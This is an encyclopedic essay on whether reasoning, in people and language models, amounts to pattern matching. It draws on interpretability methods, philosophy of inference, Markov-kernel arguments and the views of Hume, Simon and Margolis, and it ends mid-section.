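# Is Reasoning Pattern Matching? The Dispute over Thought, Language and Bias in Systems That Learn from Statistics

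## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

Pattern matching means responding to an input based on its resemblance to something already learned, which may be as specific as a single phrase or as general as an abstract template. Some psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists hold that reasoning is a form of pattern matching. Others hold that reasoning follows rules that stored patterns do not provide. The dispute began over the human mind and now also covers language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is usually then trained further to follow instructions. It is a statistical learner, which means that its behaviour comes from regularities in examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote.

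One experiment shows how much the readings can differ. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, took ordinary passages, replaced most of the content words with invented ones, and asked language models to turn the result back into English. One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". From that sentence alone, a reader can learn only that some male person did something to some thing. Given the rest of the passage, also in nonsense words, the models produced "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

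Nobody disputes the result. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think it shows a very human way of processing information, and they call pattern matching a key ingredient of real intelligence. The critic Salvaggio, replying in Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, finds the result remarkable too, but describes it as "a process of probabilities, not reason". In Salvaggio's account, a human wrote the prompt, the prompt supplies the structure, and the model only transforms it. The two descriptions contradict each other only if a process of probabilities cannot also be reason, which is the point in dispute.

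The dispute covers three questions. Can matching patterns amount to reasoning, in a person or a machine? Does a person or machine that learns from language take on its structure and prejudices? And what counts as a bias, given that researchers use the word to mean quite different things?

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

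P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model might assign most of the probability to "be". It generates text by adding a likely token to the end, then repeating the step with the longer text as input.

Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to tokens with similar uses. The token "class" starts with the same list whether the text concerns a school or a social order. The network then revises the list layer by layer, using the surrounding text. Attention heads do part of this by moving information between positions. For each token, a head computes how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in their information in proportion. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head can carry information from "class" to "it". Every layer has several heads in parallel, and some specialise, for instance in subject-verb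 agreement. The network also contains neurons, simple units that each add up their inputs, multiplied by adjustable weights, and pass on a result.

Everything the model learns is stored in those weights. During pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with real text, often trillions of words, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further, first on examples of prompts with suitable responses and later on responses that people have ranked.

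Reasoning models go through one more stage of training, in which they learn to write a chain of thought before the final answer. One reason for this is that a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps, and some problems need more. Each token the model writes becomes input for another pass, so a longer chain of thought allows more steps. The written steps may not be the ones that produce the answer, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the written steps does not always match the correctness of the answer.

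Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens. This inference leaves out later training, which has aims other than prediction, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. For example, a model might predict the number that follows "347 + 285 =" by remembering that sum or by having some way of adding, and the objective is the same in both cases. Salvaggio's remark about probabilities has this weakness, since it describes the form of the output and says little about the computation behind it. However, the fact that prediction could call for reasoning does not show that any particular model reasons. To find that out, somebody has to test the trained model or examine its internals.

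### Opening up a network

The simplest way to find out what a component does is to switch it off, a technique called ablation. A researcher overwrites the component's activity with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks how the output changes. The method is imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The network's activity carries many pieces of information at once, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Damage to any of these may stop the model from answering "Rome", so ablation doesn't show which one the component carried.

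Activation patching replaces the activity of one component of a model with that component's activity on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves every component's activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one component's activity with its saved activity from the Louvre run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component processes information about the landmark, because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. The researcher then repeats this for the other components.

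The direction of the swap matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects both words together raises the probability of "Prize".

- Put activity from a run on random words into the head, and "Prize" disappears. The head is *necessary*.
- Put the head's proper activity into a run on random words, and nothing useful happens, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". The head is not *sufficient*.
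- The neuron turns out to be both. Its proper activity already contains everything that the earlier parts contributed.

Experimenting in only one direction would have given a lopsided picture of this circuit. Real networks also have backup heads, which do little until a main head fails and then take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which backup heads made up about 70% of the lost effect. So a component can matter a good deal and still look unimportant under ablation. Such results also hold only for the kind of prompts the researcher chose.

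Interventions can settle questions that observation can't. A researcher may be able to tell from a network's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, even if the network doesn't use that information. If removing the information makes the network choose the wrong verb forms, the network was using it.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, separate *performance*, what a system does on a given test, from *competence*, what it is able to do. A student who cheats can pass an examination without knowing the subject, and one who knows it well can fail from nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction without assuming that a machine has humanlike knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence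 as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

A test score can overstate or understate a language model's ability. A model may pass because the test questions were in its training text, or because some superficial cue accompanies the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank asked models which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. The probabilities often showed a better command of grammar than the answers did. To answer the question, a model must be able to judge sentences as well as be sensitive to their grammar.

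Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across deeply nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. The models did as well as the people or better when the prompt included a few examples.

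*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two opposite mistakes to avoid in this dispute. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into a model's output too easily. Anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form.

Without limits, the distinction could excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. The extra demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the capacity in question. Experiments can test the first condition, but the second is much harder to agree on. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether counting letters is part of solving a letter puzzle by analogy or a separate demand, and the answer depends on what one takes analogy to be.

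The caution applies to people too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and 46 language models on everyday cause-and-effect problems. They point out that uneven answers alone don't establish pattern matching, because an abstract competence might show in some cases and not in others. Consistent answers don't prove that abstract rules are in use either, because a mechanism sensitive to content could produce them.

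### Three things called pattern matching

Much of the dispute arises because people use "pattern matching" for at least three different processes, which we can call retrieval, interpolation and settling.

*Retrieval* is finding a stored example and returning what goes with it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead, which holds an intelligent conversation by looking up the user's words in a gigantic database of all possible exchanges and returning the matching reply. Language models do memorise some of their training text word for word. But Millière and Buckner point out that they can memorise only a limited amount, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so retrieval can't be the whole explanation. The sentence about the chair illustrates this, since no database holds an entry for "ghanc zawk".

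*Interpolation* means handling a new case by its similarity to familiar ones, and *extrapolation* means getting a case right where the training data offer little or no support. More careful sceptics grant that language models are not databases, but claim that they interpolate well and extrapolate unreliably. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares the model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format. It is hard to say what makes two problems similar, and on a generous enough measure any success would count as interpolation.

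Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that researchers discuss pattern matching without a precise definition, and they supply one that a computer can check. Suppose that each input is three symbols long and that the answer comes about in two hops:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first two symbols determine a hidden value, which determines the answer together with the third symbol. The learner is given only inputs and answers. Suppose that in the training data, the opening pairs AB and CD always lead to the same answer when followed by the same third symbol. The learner can then treat the pairs as interchangeable, so after training on ABE it can work out CDE. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally *k*-equivalent if the data contain at least *k* such shared contexts and the answers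 agree in every one. An input is within *coverage* if a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments connects it to an input in the training data. Pattern matching, by this definition, is generalisation through these swaps, so it extends exactly as far as coverage does.

They then trained a small GPT-2-style network from scratch on tasks of this form with 50 symbols. Given 10,000 examples, its accuracy on new inputs rose with the number of shared contexts supporting the necessary swap. Outside coverage it never did better than chance, about one in fifty. Chang and colleagues had built the two functions at random to rule out every other route to the answer, so no learner, human or machine, could have done better there. The coverage boundary is more useful on a task that does contain a further regularity, where success outside coverage would show that something other than pattern matching in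 this sense was going on.

*Settling* is the oldest idea of the three in the study of neural networks, and the least familiar outside it. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, illustrates it with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face left or right. Rumelhart's network has 16 units. Each one stands for a hypothesis about one corner, for example that it is the lower left corner of the front face. Eight units belong to each way of seeing the cube. Compatible hypotheses excite one another and incompatible ones inhibit one another. From a blank start a few neighbouring units come on by chance, recruit others on their own side and suppress their rivals, until the whole network rests (almost always) in one reading of the drawing. Mathematically, it climbs towards a peak in a measure of fit:

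G = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ + Σᵢ inputᵢ aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and inputᵢ is the evidence from the drawing. The peak is the state that best satisfies many constraints at once, and it need not match any stored example.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have this process in mind for the nonsense sentence. Its grammatical frame allows countless meanings, as does every other frame in the passage, but very few meanings fit all of them together. Rumelhart's units adjust to one another, back and forth, until nothing changes, whereas a language model sends activity forward through its layers once for each token. "Settling" is therefore an analogy when applied to language models, and experiments on the inside of the network are needed to determine how good an analogy it is.

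Much of the dispute is at cross purposes because critics and defenders use "pattern matching" for different processes among these three. A critic who says that a model is *merely* pattern matching usually means retrieval or interpolation. Studdiford and Lupyan summarise the charge as one of shallow association, in which the model infers that a glass may break when knocked over only because "glass" and "break" occur together in text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* makes the same complaint about "smoke" and "fire". A defender who says that reasoning *is* pattern matching means settling, over patterns of any degree of abstraction. Proof that a model is not a database therefore doesn't answer a critic who meant interpolation, and a failure of shallow association doesn't count against the defender's claim.

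Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) remark in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that if patterns can have any level of abstraction, as the defender's broad sense allows, essentially everything they study counts as pattern matching. They therefore tested a narrower claim, a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, on which surface regularities such as which words tend to occur together explain what a model does. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no sample output, and chose rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. They tested four models, one of them both with and without a chain of thought, and each produced 50 outputs per rule. The outputs moved in the direction the instructions called for and sometimes matched a translation key exactly, though some models did far better than others. This is good evidence against an explanation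 from surface statistics alone. It leaves open whether the richer process should be called reasoning, and Zimmerman and colleagues do not claim that it should.

The broad sense has content because it implies a prediction. If a system responds to the whole configuration, then changing the subject matter should alter its answers even when the change is irrelevant to the logic. Studdiford and Lupyan give the example of Ali, who stands with Chicago to the north and then turns around. Chicago is still to the north. If a painting replaces Chicago, the geometry is identical, so anyone who simply applies the geometry should find the two problems equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan expect the painting to be harder, because it brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions. A defender of rules can answer that people have the abstract model but apply it imperfectly because they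 lack time or memory. That possibility makes the matter hard to decide from behaviour alone.

### Three senses of "bias"

The word "bias" is in a similar state. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, warns that its spread through everyday talk, philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence threatens to make the concept too mixed for systematic study. Three of its senses matter here:

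- An *inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well.
- A *systematic error in judgement* is a tendency to go wrong repeatedly in the same direction, as when people accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion.
- A *prejudice* is a bias about a social group that people judge harmful or unfair.

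## What makes a step in thought a piece of reasoning?

Suppose someone believes that all whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air, and then comes to believe that all whales breathe air. They may have worked this out from the two premises. Or they may have remembered it from school, or the word "whale" may have made them picture one spouting. The beliefs are the same in every case, so the first case must count as reasoning because of how the person got from the premises to the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how a thinker must make that step for it to be reasoning, and some require far more of the thinker than others. A language model that completes the whale argument could count as reasoning on some accounts and not on others.

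### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The most demanding account is Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), which sets aside fast processing below awareness and considers reasoning as something a person does. It proposes the *taking condition*, which says that in an inference, the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. A habitually depressed man may think "I am having so much fun", and this may directly cause him, every time, to think how much suffering there is in the world. Boghossian thinks the man has not inferred the second thought from the first, because he doesn't regard the first as supporting the second.

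Boghossian finds further support for the condition in two puzzles. A mathematician who learns that a step was only probable ought to be troubled, while a scientist need not be, and the difference seems to be how each took the premises to support the conclusion. The second puzzle is that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, yet it seems impossible to infer it directly from them. Without the long proof in between, hardly anyone could take the axioms to support the theorem.

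On Boghossian's account, the person thinking about whales must judge both premises true and draw the conclusion partly because they take the premises to support it. Wright (2012) pointed out that people also infer from suppositions and from claims they think false. Someone can suppose that all whales are fish, and infer that they have gills, to show that the supposition is wrong. Boghossian accepts such cases and thinks his account extends to them.

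It is harder to say what it is to take premises to support a conclusion. Suppose it is to have a further belief, that if all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, then all whales breathe air. If that belief becomes a premise, the thinker must take all three premises to support the conclusion. That requires a fourth premise, then a fifth, and the thinker never reaches the conclusion. Lewis Carroll published this regress in 1895. Boghossian considers keeping the extra belief in the background instead, but a premise differs from a background belief in that the thinker bases the conclusion on it, and the account was meant to explain basing. A belief about support also looks too sophisticated for a child playing hide-and-seek who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding elsewhere.

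Perhaps, then, taking is following a rule. This would explain why someone who can draw the conclusion about whales can draw similar ones about things they barely understand. But to follow a rule, rather than conform to it by accident, the thinker seemingly has to grasp the rule, notice that the present case meets its conditions, and conclude what it requires. Drawing that conclusion is already an inference, so the regress returns. Boghossian also rejects the idea that following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it, because a person's dispositions are finite while the rule covers infinitely many cases, and because the rule is supposed to explain those dispositions.

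Boghossian ultimately treats rule-following as something nobody can analyse further, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness. In a later paper, he observes that the original paper's main example, a quick inference from last night's rain to this morning's wet streets, seems to involve no state of taking, although an adult could form one. On the face of it, the condition describes careful, reflective argument better than it describes most of the inferences people make.

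To meet the condition, a machine would need beliefs, and would have to draw its conclusion because it took those beliefs to support it. Asking the machine for its reasons would not settle whether it had done so. A chatbot will readily cite the two premises about whales, but Boghossian treats even a person's readiness to cite a reason as only evidence that they drew the conclusion for that reason. Millière and Buckner note that if language models have no beliefs or intentions, accounts of this kind imply that they cannot reason. Whether they have any is controversial. It is also hard to know what to look for in a machine as long as nobody can say what taking a belief to support a conclusion consists of.

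### Rules that nobody has to represent

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, avoid Carroll's regress by denying that a thinker must represent the rule. They begin with evidence that people infer without noticing. In an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, participants read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they did not consciously see it. This made q easier to process. Showing q in the same way did not make p easier to process, even though the participants had just read both parts. The effect occurred for the valid inference from p to q but not for the fallacious one from q to p, whereas a simple association between p and q should work in either direction.

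Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step of this kind a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another qualifies under these conditions:

- Both states have a sentence-like structure. "All whales are mammals" divides into definite parts, whereas any scrap of a picture of a whale still shows some bit of whale.
- A rule built into the architecture of the mind leads from the first state to the second because of that structure.
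- No other factor is responsible for the step.

A rule is built in if, other things being equal, states that fit its first half produce states that fit its second half. In the whale example, the rule would lead from ALL F ARE G and ALL G ARE H to ALL F ARE H. The thinker need not know the rule, much as a mechanical adding machine carries the one because of how its gears are arranged, without containing any instruction to carry.

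On this view, inference also differs from association in how it can change. Suppose you learn that some mammals don't breathe air. If you had been inferring that whales breathe air because they are mammals, you would stop, since you would no longer believe one of your premises. If you had merely associated whales with breath, the association would remain, and only repeated experience of one without the other would weaken it.

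Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured, though many people would say that the second can be inferred directly from the first. Without that linking thought, they count the step as an association, even if it began as an inference and became automatic through repetition. By the same standard, a sailor who goes straight from "that's a whale" to "it will come up for air" isn't inferring, and much fluent expert thinking might not count as inference either. They accept that experiments could prove them wrong, because their account predicts that steps that skip the linking thought should fade under the kind of training that extinguishes associations.

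They treat taking as an optional addition to a bare inferential transition. In a *rich* inferential transition, the thinker is also disposed to endorse the step with a thought containing "therefore". A logician who rejects a rule in theory might still make transitions that follow it, while refusing to endorse them. A machine could make bare transitions without awareness or any opinion about what supports what, if it had sentence-like internal states and a rule that worked on their structure.

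### Steps that work for any content

Some thinking doesn't take the form of sentences, and *Non-Inferential Transitions*, a follow-up to the work on bare transitions, grants that steps between mental images are harder to fit into a theory based on syntax. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a distinction based on how a system processes its representations, whatever their format.

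Shea starts with a basic image classifier that learns to answer "train" to one set of images and "cherry" to another. The right response to trains is almost no guide to the right response to cherries. This is *content-specific computation*, in which the correctness of each step depends on the particular things represented. In *non-content-specific computation*, one principle handles every input, whatever it is about. Millière and Buckner illustrate the contrast with a model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which is a content-specific disposition, and the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", which applies in the same way to anything.

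A person or machine could complete the whale argument by either kind of computation. A model might have learned that "breathe air" tends to follow text about whales and mammals. That association is content-specific, so it wouldn't help with "all blickets are wugs, and all wugs hum". A model with a general procedure would conclude that all blickets hum just as it concludes that all whales breathe air. Shea doesn't regard the content-specific kind as a defect. It takes a lot of training but runs quickly afterwards, and it is probably a good model of much that people do automatically. Shea thinks human thinking uses both kinds and that concepts connect them, since the concept of a whale can bring a spout to mind and also serve as a term in a syllogism.

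Whether a system uses a general principle depends on the level at which we describe it, so any claim that it does or doesn't has to specify the level. Shea's classifier is content-specific at the level of activity patterns across whole layers. But at lower levels, each unit adds up its weighted inputs by the same arithmetic, and the computer running the network executes general instructions. Shea focuses on the layer patterns because that is the level at which the network does the task it was trained to do.

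A general procedure can also rely on similarity. Shea describes game-playing networks that keep an explicit record of past situations. When a new screen appears, the network finds the most similar screens on record and averages the rewards that followed them, giving more weight to closer matches. The averaging works the same way for any screen, but its results always depend on resemblance to stored cases. A system can therefore match patterns by a procedure that doesn't depend on content, so it is a mistake to treat pattern matching and general rules as mutually exclusive or as the only two options.

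### Inference without language

Buckner's account, published in 2019, sets what Millière and Buckner call a lower bound for inference. It is meant to include the flexible thinking of animals without language, so it doesn't require sentence-like representations or logical rules. An animal can infer by using a rich representation, such as a mental map, to sort a new situation by its similarity to others, and by relying on rules of thumb that work well in its surroundings.

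An animal without language is unlikely to think that *all* mammals breathe air. The nearest equivalent is a practical inference about how to act. A polar bear that has learned to wait for seals at holes in the ice might see a beluga whale for the first time, treat it as the same sort of prey, and wait at a hole. The bear has made something like the whale inference if it waits because it has a flexible grasp of how such animals move and surface, but not if the sight of any pale shape in the water triggers waiting as a fixed reaction.

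A language model reasons in this minimal sense only if general procedures that respond to structure guide the changes in its embeddings. This lower bound excludes retrieving memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, but allows much of what critics dismiss as pattern matching. Its weakness is that it leaves open exactly how general a procedure has to be, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could both accept it and still disagree about the same model.

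### Is a language model only a Markov kernel?

Some sceptics think that no language model can reason, because of the kind of thing it is, so there is no need to examine any particular one. Højer (2025) gives this argument a mathematical form in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Common definitions describe reasoning as logical, systematic thinking, but Højer complains that researchers in language processing now apply the word to a format of output, the written chain of thought, regardless of the process that produced it.

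The argument treats a language model as a *Markov kernel*, a function that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. If the model can read at most L tokens, then for any text x within that limit

κ(· | x) = the probabilities of each possible next token, given x

Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect, which makes the process a Markov chain of order L. What people call the model's logic is then a pattern in κ, and Højer proposes two ways to measure it. Let t be any change to the text that preserves its logic, such as stating the premises about whales in the opposite order. Let y be a conclusion that follows from x by some rule:

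distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly consistent model would have an ε of zero, and one that always drew the conclusion would have a δ of zero. But training only pushes a model to match the frequencies in its data. It doesn't enforce a small ε or δ, and models often violate logical consistency. Højer concludes that models reproduce regularities that resemble logic, and recommends that researchers speak of "inference" in the statistical sense of going from data to a prediction.

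The first measure is useful because it turns a vague charge of inconsistency into a number. The second needs repair because even a flawless reasoner would score badly on it. If two different conclusions follow from the same text by the same rule, they can't both have a probability above one half.

A system can fit the Markov description and still follow rules. For example, a short program could read the last L characters of a text, find two sentences of the form "All F are G" and "All G are H", and print "All F are H". This program is a Markov kernel that always gives a single continuation a probability of 1. If any machine follows a rule, this one does. The next state of any computer with a finite memory depends only on its present state and input. This is also true of a computer running the symbolic logic programs that critics contrast with language models. The Markov property limits the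 information on which the next output can depend, but not how the system produces the output from that information.

A model that fits this description still has to compute nearly all of its answers rather than look them up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 50,000 to the power of 1,000 possible full windows, a number with about 4,700 digits, and no network could store a separate answer for each. The model may compute its answers by crude similarity or by something closer to a rule, and κ is compatible with either. Markov processes are usually called "memoryless", which can mislead here because whatever the model writes becomes part of x. An intermediate conclusion therefore stays available to later steps while it remains in the window.

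A model with a finite window cannot use a premise that it can no longer read, and no finite system, including a person, can run through the infinitely many cases that a logical rule covers. A kernel amounts to a list of dispositions, and Boghossian's objection to dispositions applies whether the list describes a model or a person. Anyone who uses that objection against machines therefore has to identify something in people besides their dispositions.

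For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule is built into a system if it describes what the system would do without performance errors, and real errors may be frequent. Occasional inconsistency, an ε above zero, is therefore compatible with a built-in rule. To avoid excusing every deviation, they count one as an error only if another system interrupted the process or something went wrong at a lower level, as when a blow to the head disrupts a train of thought. This test is harder to apply inside a single trained network, where it is less clear what interrupts what. However, Millière and Buckner cite evidence of a circuit for syllogisms that works across contents but fails when the model's knowledge of the world conflicts with the logic, which is roughly the arrangement this defence would need.

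### The appearance of abduction

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* considers *abduction*, which is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a sailor sees a spout on the horizon and concludes that there is a whale. *Inference to the best explanation* adds a comparison between rival hypotheses. The paper argues that language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to perform abduction. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, and then pick the battery as most likely "based on your description". According to the paper, the model makes this choice without weighing the causes. It has learned to write like people, who usually end an explanation by naming the most likely cause.

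The word "stochastic" gives this argument little support. The paper points out that whether a process counts as random depends on the level of description. A man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads looks unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know about the coin. A user can also remove the randomness from a model's choice of words by having it always pick the most probable token, but that wouldn't reassure any sceptic.

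Probability is no obstacle either. Bayes' theorem says how to weigh a hypothesis h against evidence e:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The paper concedes that a medical program which uses probabilities in this way to find the most likely diagnosis effectively performs inference to the best explanation. So a system that only calculates can perform such inference. The real objection must be that a language model's probabilities are about the next word, whereas the medical program's are about diseases. That is true of the output, but the fact that a network outputs words doesn't show whether it compares something like diagnoses in choosing them.

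A better argument is that models can't test their explanations against the world on their own. They readily produce explanations even when the right answer is "I don't know." The paper adds that developers confirm this limitation when they attach search engines or calculators to make up for it. But a doctor who orders a blood test also relies on an outside tool, and we don't conclude that the doctor wasn't reasoning.

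The paper's replies to objections make its thesis difficult to refute. When a model beats people at a puzzle, the paper replies that it may have seen many similar puzzles in training, but it treats a failure as proof that the model lacks understanding. The paper's conclusion says that a language model "proves nothing", yet Millière and Buckner report that the best models increasingly solve advanced mathematics competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. A defender of the paper could fairly answer that a valid proof need not come from a valid process, but then the dispute is about the process, and general remarks about statistics won't settle it.

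### How far does the charge of redescription reach?

Both arguments rely on the fact that language models learn by predicting text, so both are open to Millière and Buckner's charge of a "redescription fallacy". Millière and Buckner mention a comparison with natural selection that Grzankowski and colleagues use to explain the mistake. Selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that leaving descendants is all that people do, or that they can't do algebra. Likewise, a training objective explains why a system came to have its abilities, but not what those abilities are.

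This reply weakens Højer's argument where it moves from "training doesn't enforce logical consistency" to "the model's consistency is only a regularity of the data", because training can produce consistency without guaranteeing it. Højer also describes the modern language model as still optimising for the most likely next token given a corpus, which leaves out the later training that rewards other things. Højer is right that consistency isn't guaranteed, but the same is true of people, and few would conclude from this that people don't reason.

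Millière and Buckner also give a counterexample to the claim that learning from statistics can never yield general rules. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to trace the values of variables through short programs. It began with shallow shortcuts but eventually learned from examples a procedure that worked whatever the variables and values were, which makes the computation non-content-specific. This shows that a network trained on a formal task can learn such computation, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary text does.

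The reply doesn't refute every argument based on what a model is. Mathematicians can prove that a transformer of a certain design can't solve certain problems without changes to the design or extra steps, however it is trained. But these proofs cover only particular tasks, so they don't show that a system never reasons.

It also doesn't answer an objection from Stoljar and Zhang, discussed in a note by Millière and Buckner, that isn't about training. Stoljar and Zhang argue that a language model has evidence only about words. Its premises would concern facts such as how often "whale" occurs near "mammal", which don't support conclusions about whales. A system that drew such conclusions from them would be too irrational to count as thinking about whales, though it might still think about words. Millière and Buckner reply that a model's internal states may represent the world as well as language,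 because part of its training selects for states that lead to factually accurate answers. If so, its premises can be about whales. This reply depends on a contested theory of how a state comes to represent something. Even if it succeeds, it shows only what the premises can be about, and leaves open whether the model takes them to support a conclusion, as the taking condition requires.

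## Why do some hold that reasoning is pattern matching?

People who hold that reasoning is pattern matching mostly start from how people actually move from one thought to the next, rather than from a definition of reasoning. Their case goes back to the eighteenth century, and the writers they rely on did not all make the same claim.

### Habit and expertise

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why people expect one event to follow another. Someone who has seen only one object move when another struck it can't conclude that every object will move when struck. After a thousand such collisions everyone expects it, although the thousandth is no different from the first. Hume argued that reason can't explain the change, because anyone using reason alone would draw the same conclusions from one example as from all of them. A geometer who studies one circle reaches the same conclusions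 as one who studies every circle in the universe. Hume concluded that the expectation must come from custom or habit, a tendency to repeat what we have done before without any argument for doing so.

Lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario describe Hume's second argument, which is about animals. Animals learn from experience, since otherwise nobody could train them, and they presumably don't work out effects from causes by argument. So they must learn by habit, and since people are like animals, people probably do too.

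The first argument can be challenged, because repetition can supply a reason as well as a habit. Further collisions help rule out other explanations of the earlier ones, such as a hidden magnet. But anyone who reasons this way already assumes that past cases are a guide to future ones, and Hume thought no argument could show this without assuming it.

Hume supports the modern thesis less than he may seem to. He exempts mathematics, using the circle as an example of what reason does without habit. He also concludes that inferences from experience are effects of custom, "not of reasoning". Modern defenders of the thesis accept much of his psychology but call the habit a kind of reasoning.

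Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, applies a similar idea to experts in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), where he concludes that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He imagines a cook who is asked how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers promptly, and adds that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition. On Simon's account, the situation gave her a cue, and the cue gave her access to information in her memory. We recognise a friend in the same way, without knowing which features we used to do it.

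Simon models recognition with *productions*, instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". A doctor's production might have a set of symptoms as its condition and a diagnosis as its action. The condition can include a goal, so that the same symptoms lead to a diagnosis in the surgery but not at a dinner party. Because Simon explains recognition with rules, his account is hard to use in support of the view that reasoning works without them.

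Simon doesn't think expertise is only recognition either. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once moves quickly and hardly looks ahead, but in a tournament spends much more time analysing possible continuations. Simon reports that the quick play is only a little weaker. This suggests that most of a master's strength comes from recognition and that analysis adds a little.

### From one recognition to a chain of them

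Recognition seems to take a single step, while an argument can have many. Howard Margolis, a scholar of public policy, proposed a solution in *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1987). Bechtel and Abrahamsen explain in *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002) that, for Margolis, a person works through a problem by a series of recognitions, each of which serves as a cue for the next.

Margolis distinguishes *seeing-that* from *reasoning-why*. A doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. The reasons the doctor then gives come from a further series of recognitions, in smaller steps, rather than from looking back at how the judgement arose. These further recognitions may support the judgement or overturn it.

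Darwin is one of Margolis's historical examples. Most biologists then thought that each species had its own essence and was sharply distinct from the others. Lyell's geology had taught Darwin to see gradual change in rocks, and on the voyage of the *Beagle* he began to see it in living things. Later he filled in the small steps that allowed other people to see the same pattern. The story is plausible, but one could tell a similar story about almost any discovery in hindsight.

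Massaro, in a review of Margolis's *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition*, describes seven abilities that Margolis believes evolved one from another. The first is simple feedback, as when a moth flies towards a light, followed by pattern recognition, learning, choice, judgement, reasoning and calculation. In his view, reasoning is judgement with language added. Since Margolis thinks no step requires a radically new structure, he holds that we should explain rule-following by pattern recognition, not the reverse.

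### Pencil, paper and imagined circles

Calculation is the hardest of these abilities to explain as recognition. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues asked how a mind that works by settling into a stable state could do mathematics. They answered that people turn hard problems into easy ones by making marks they can look at.

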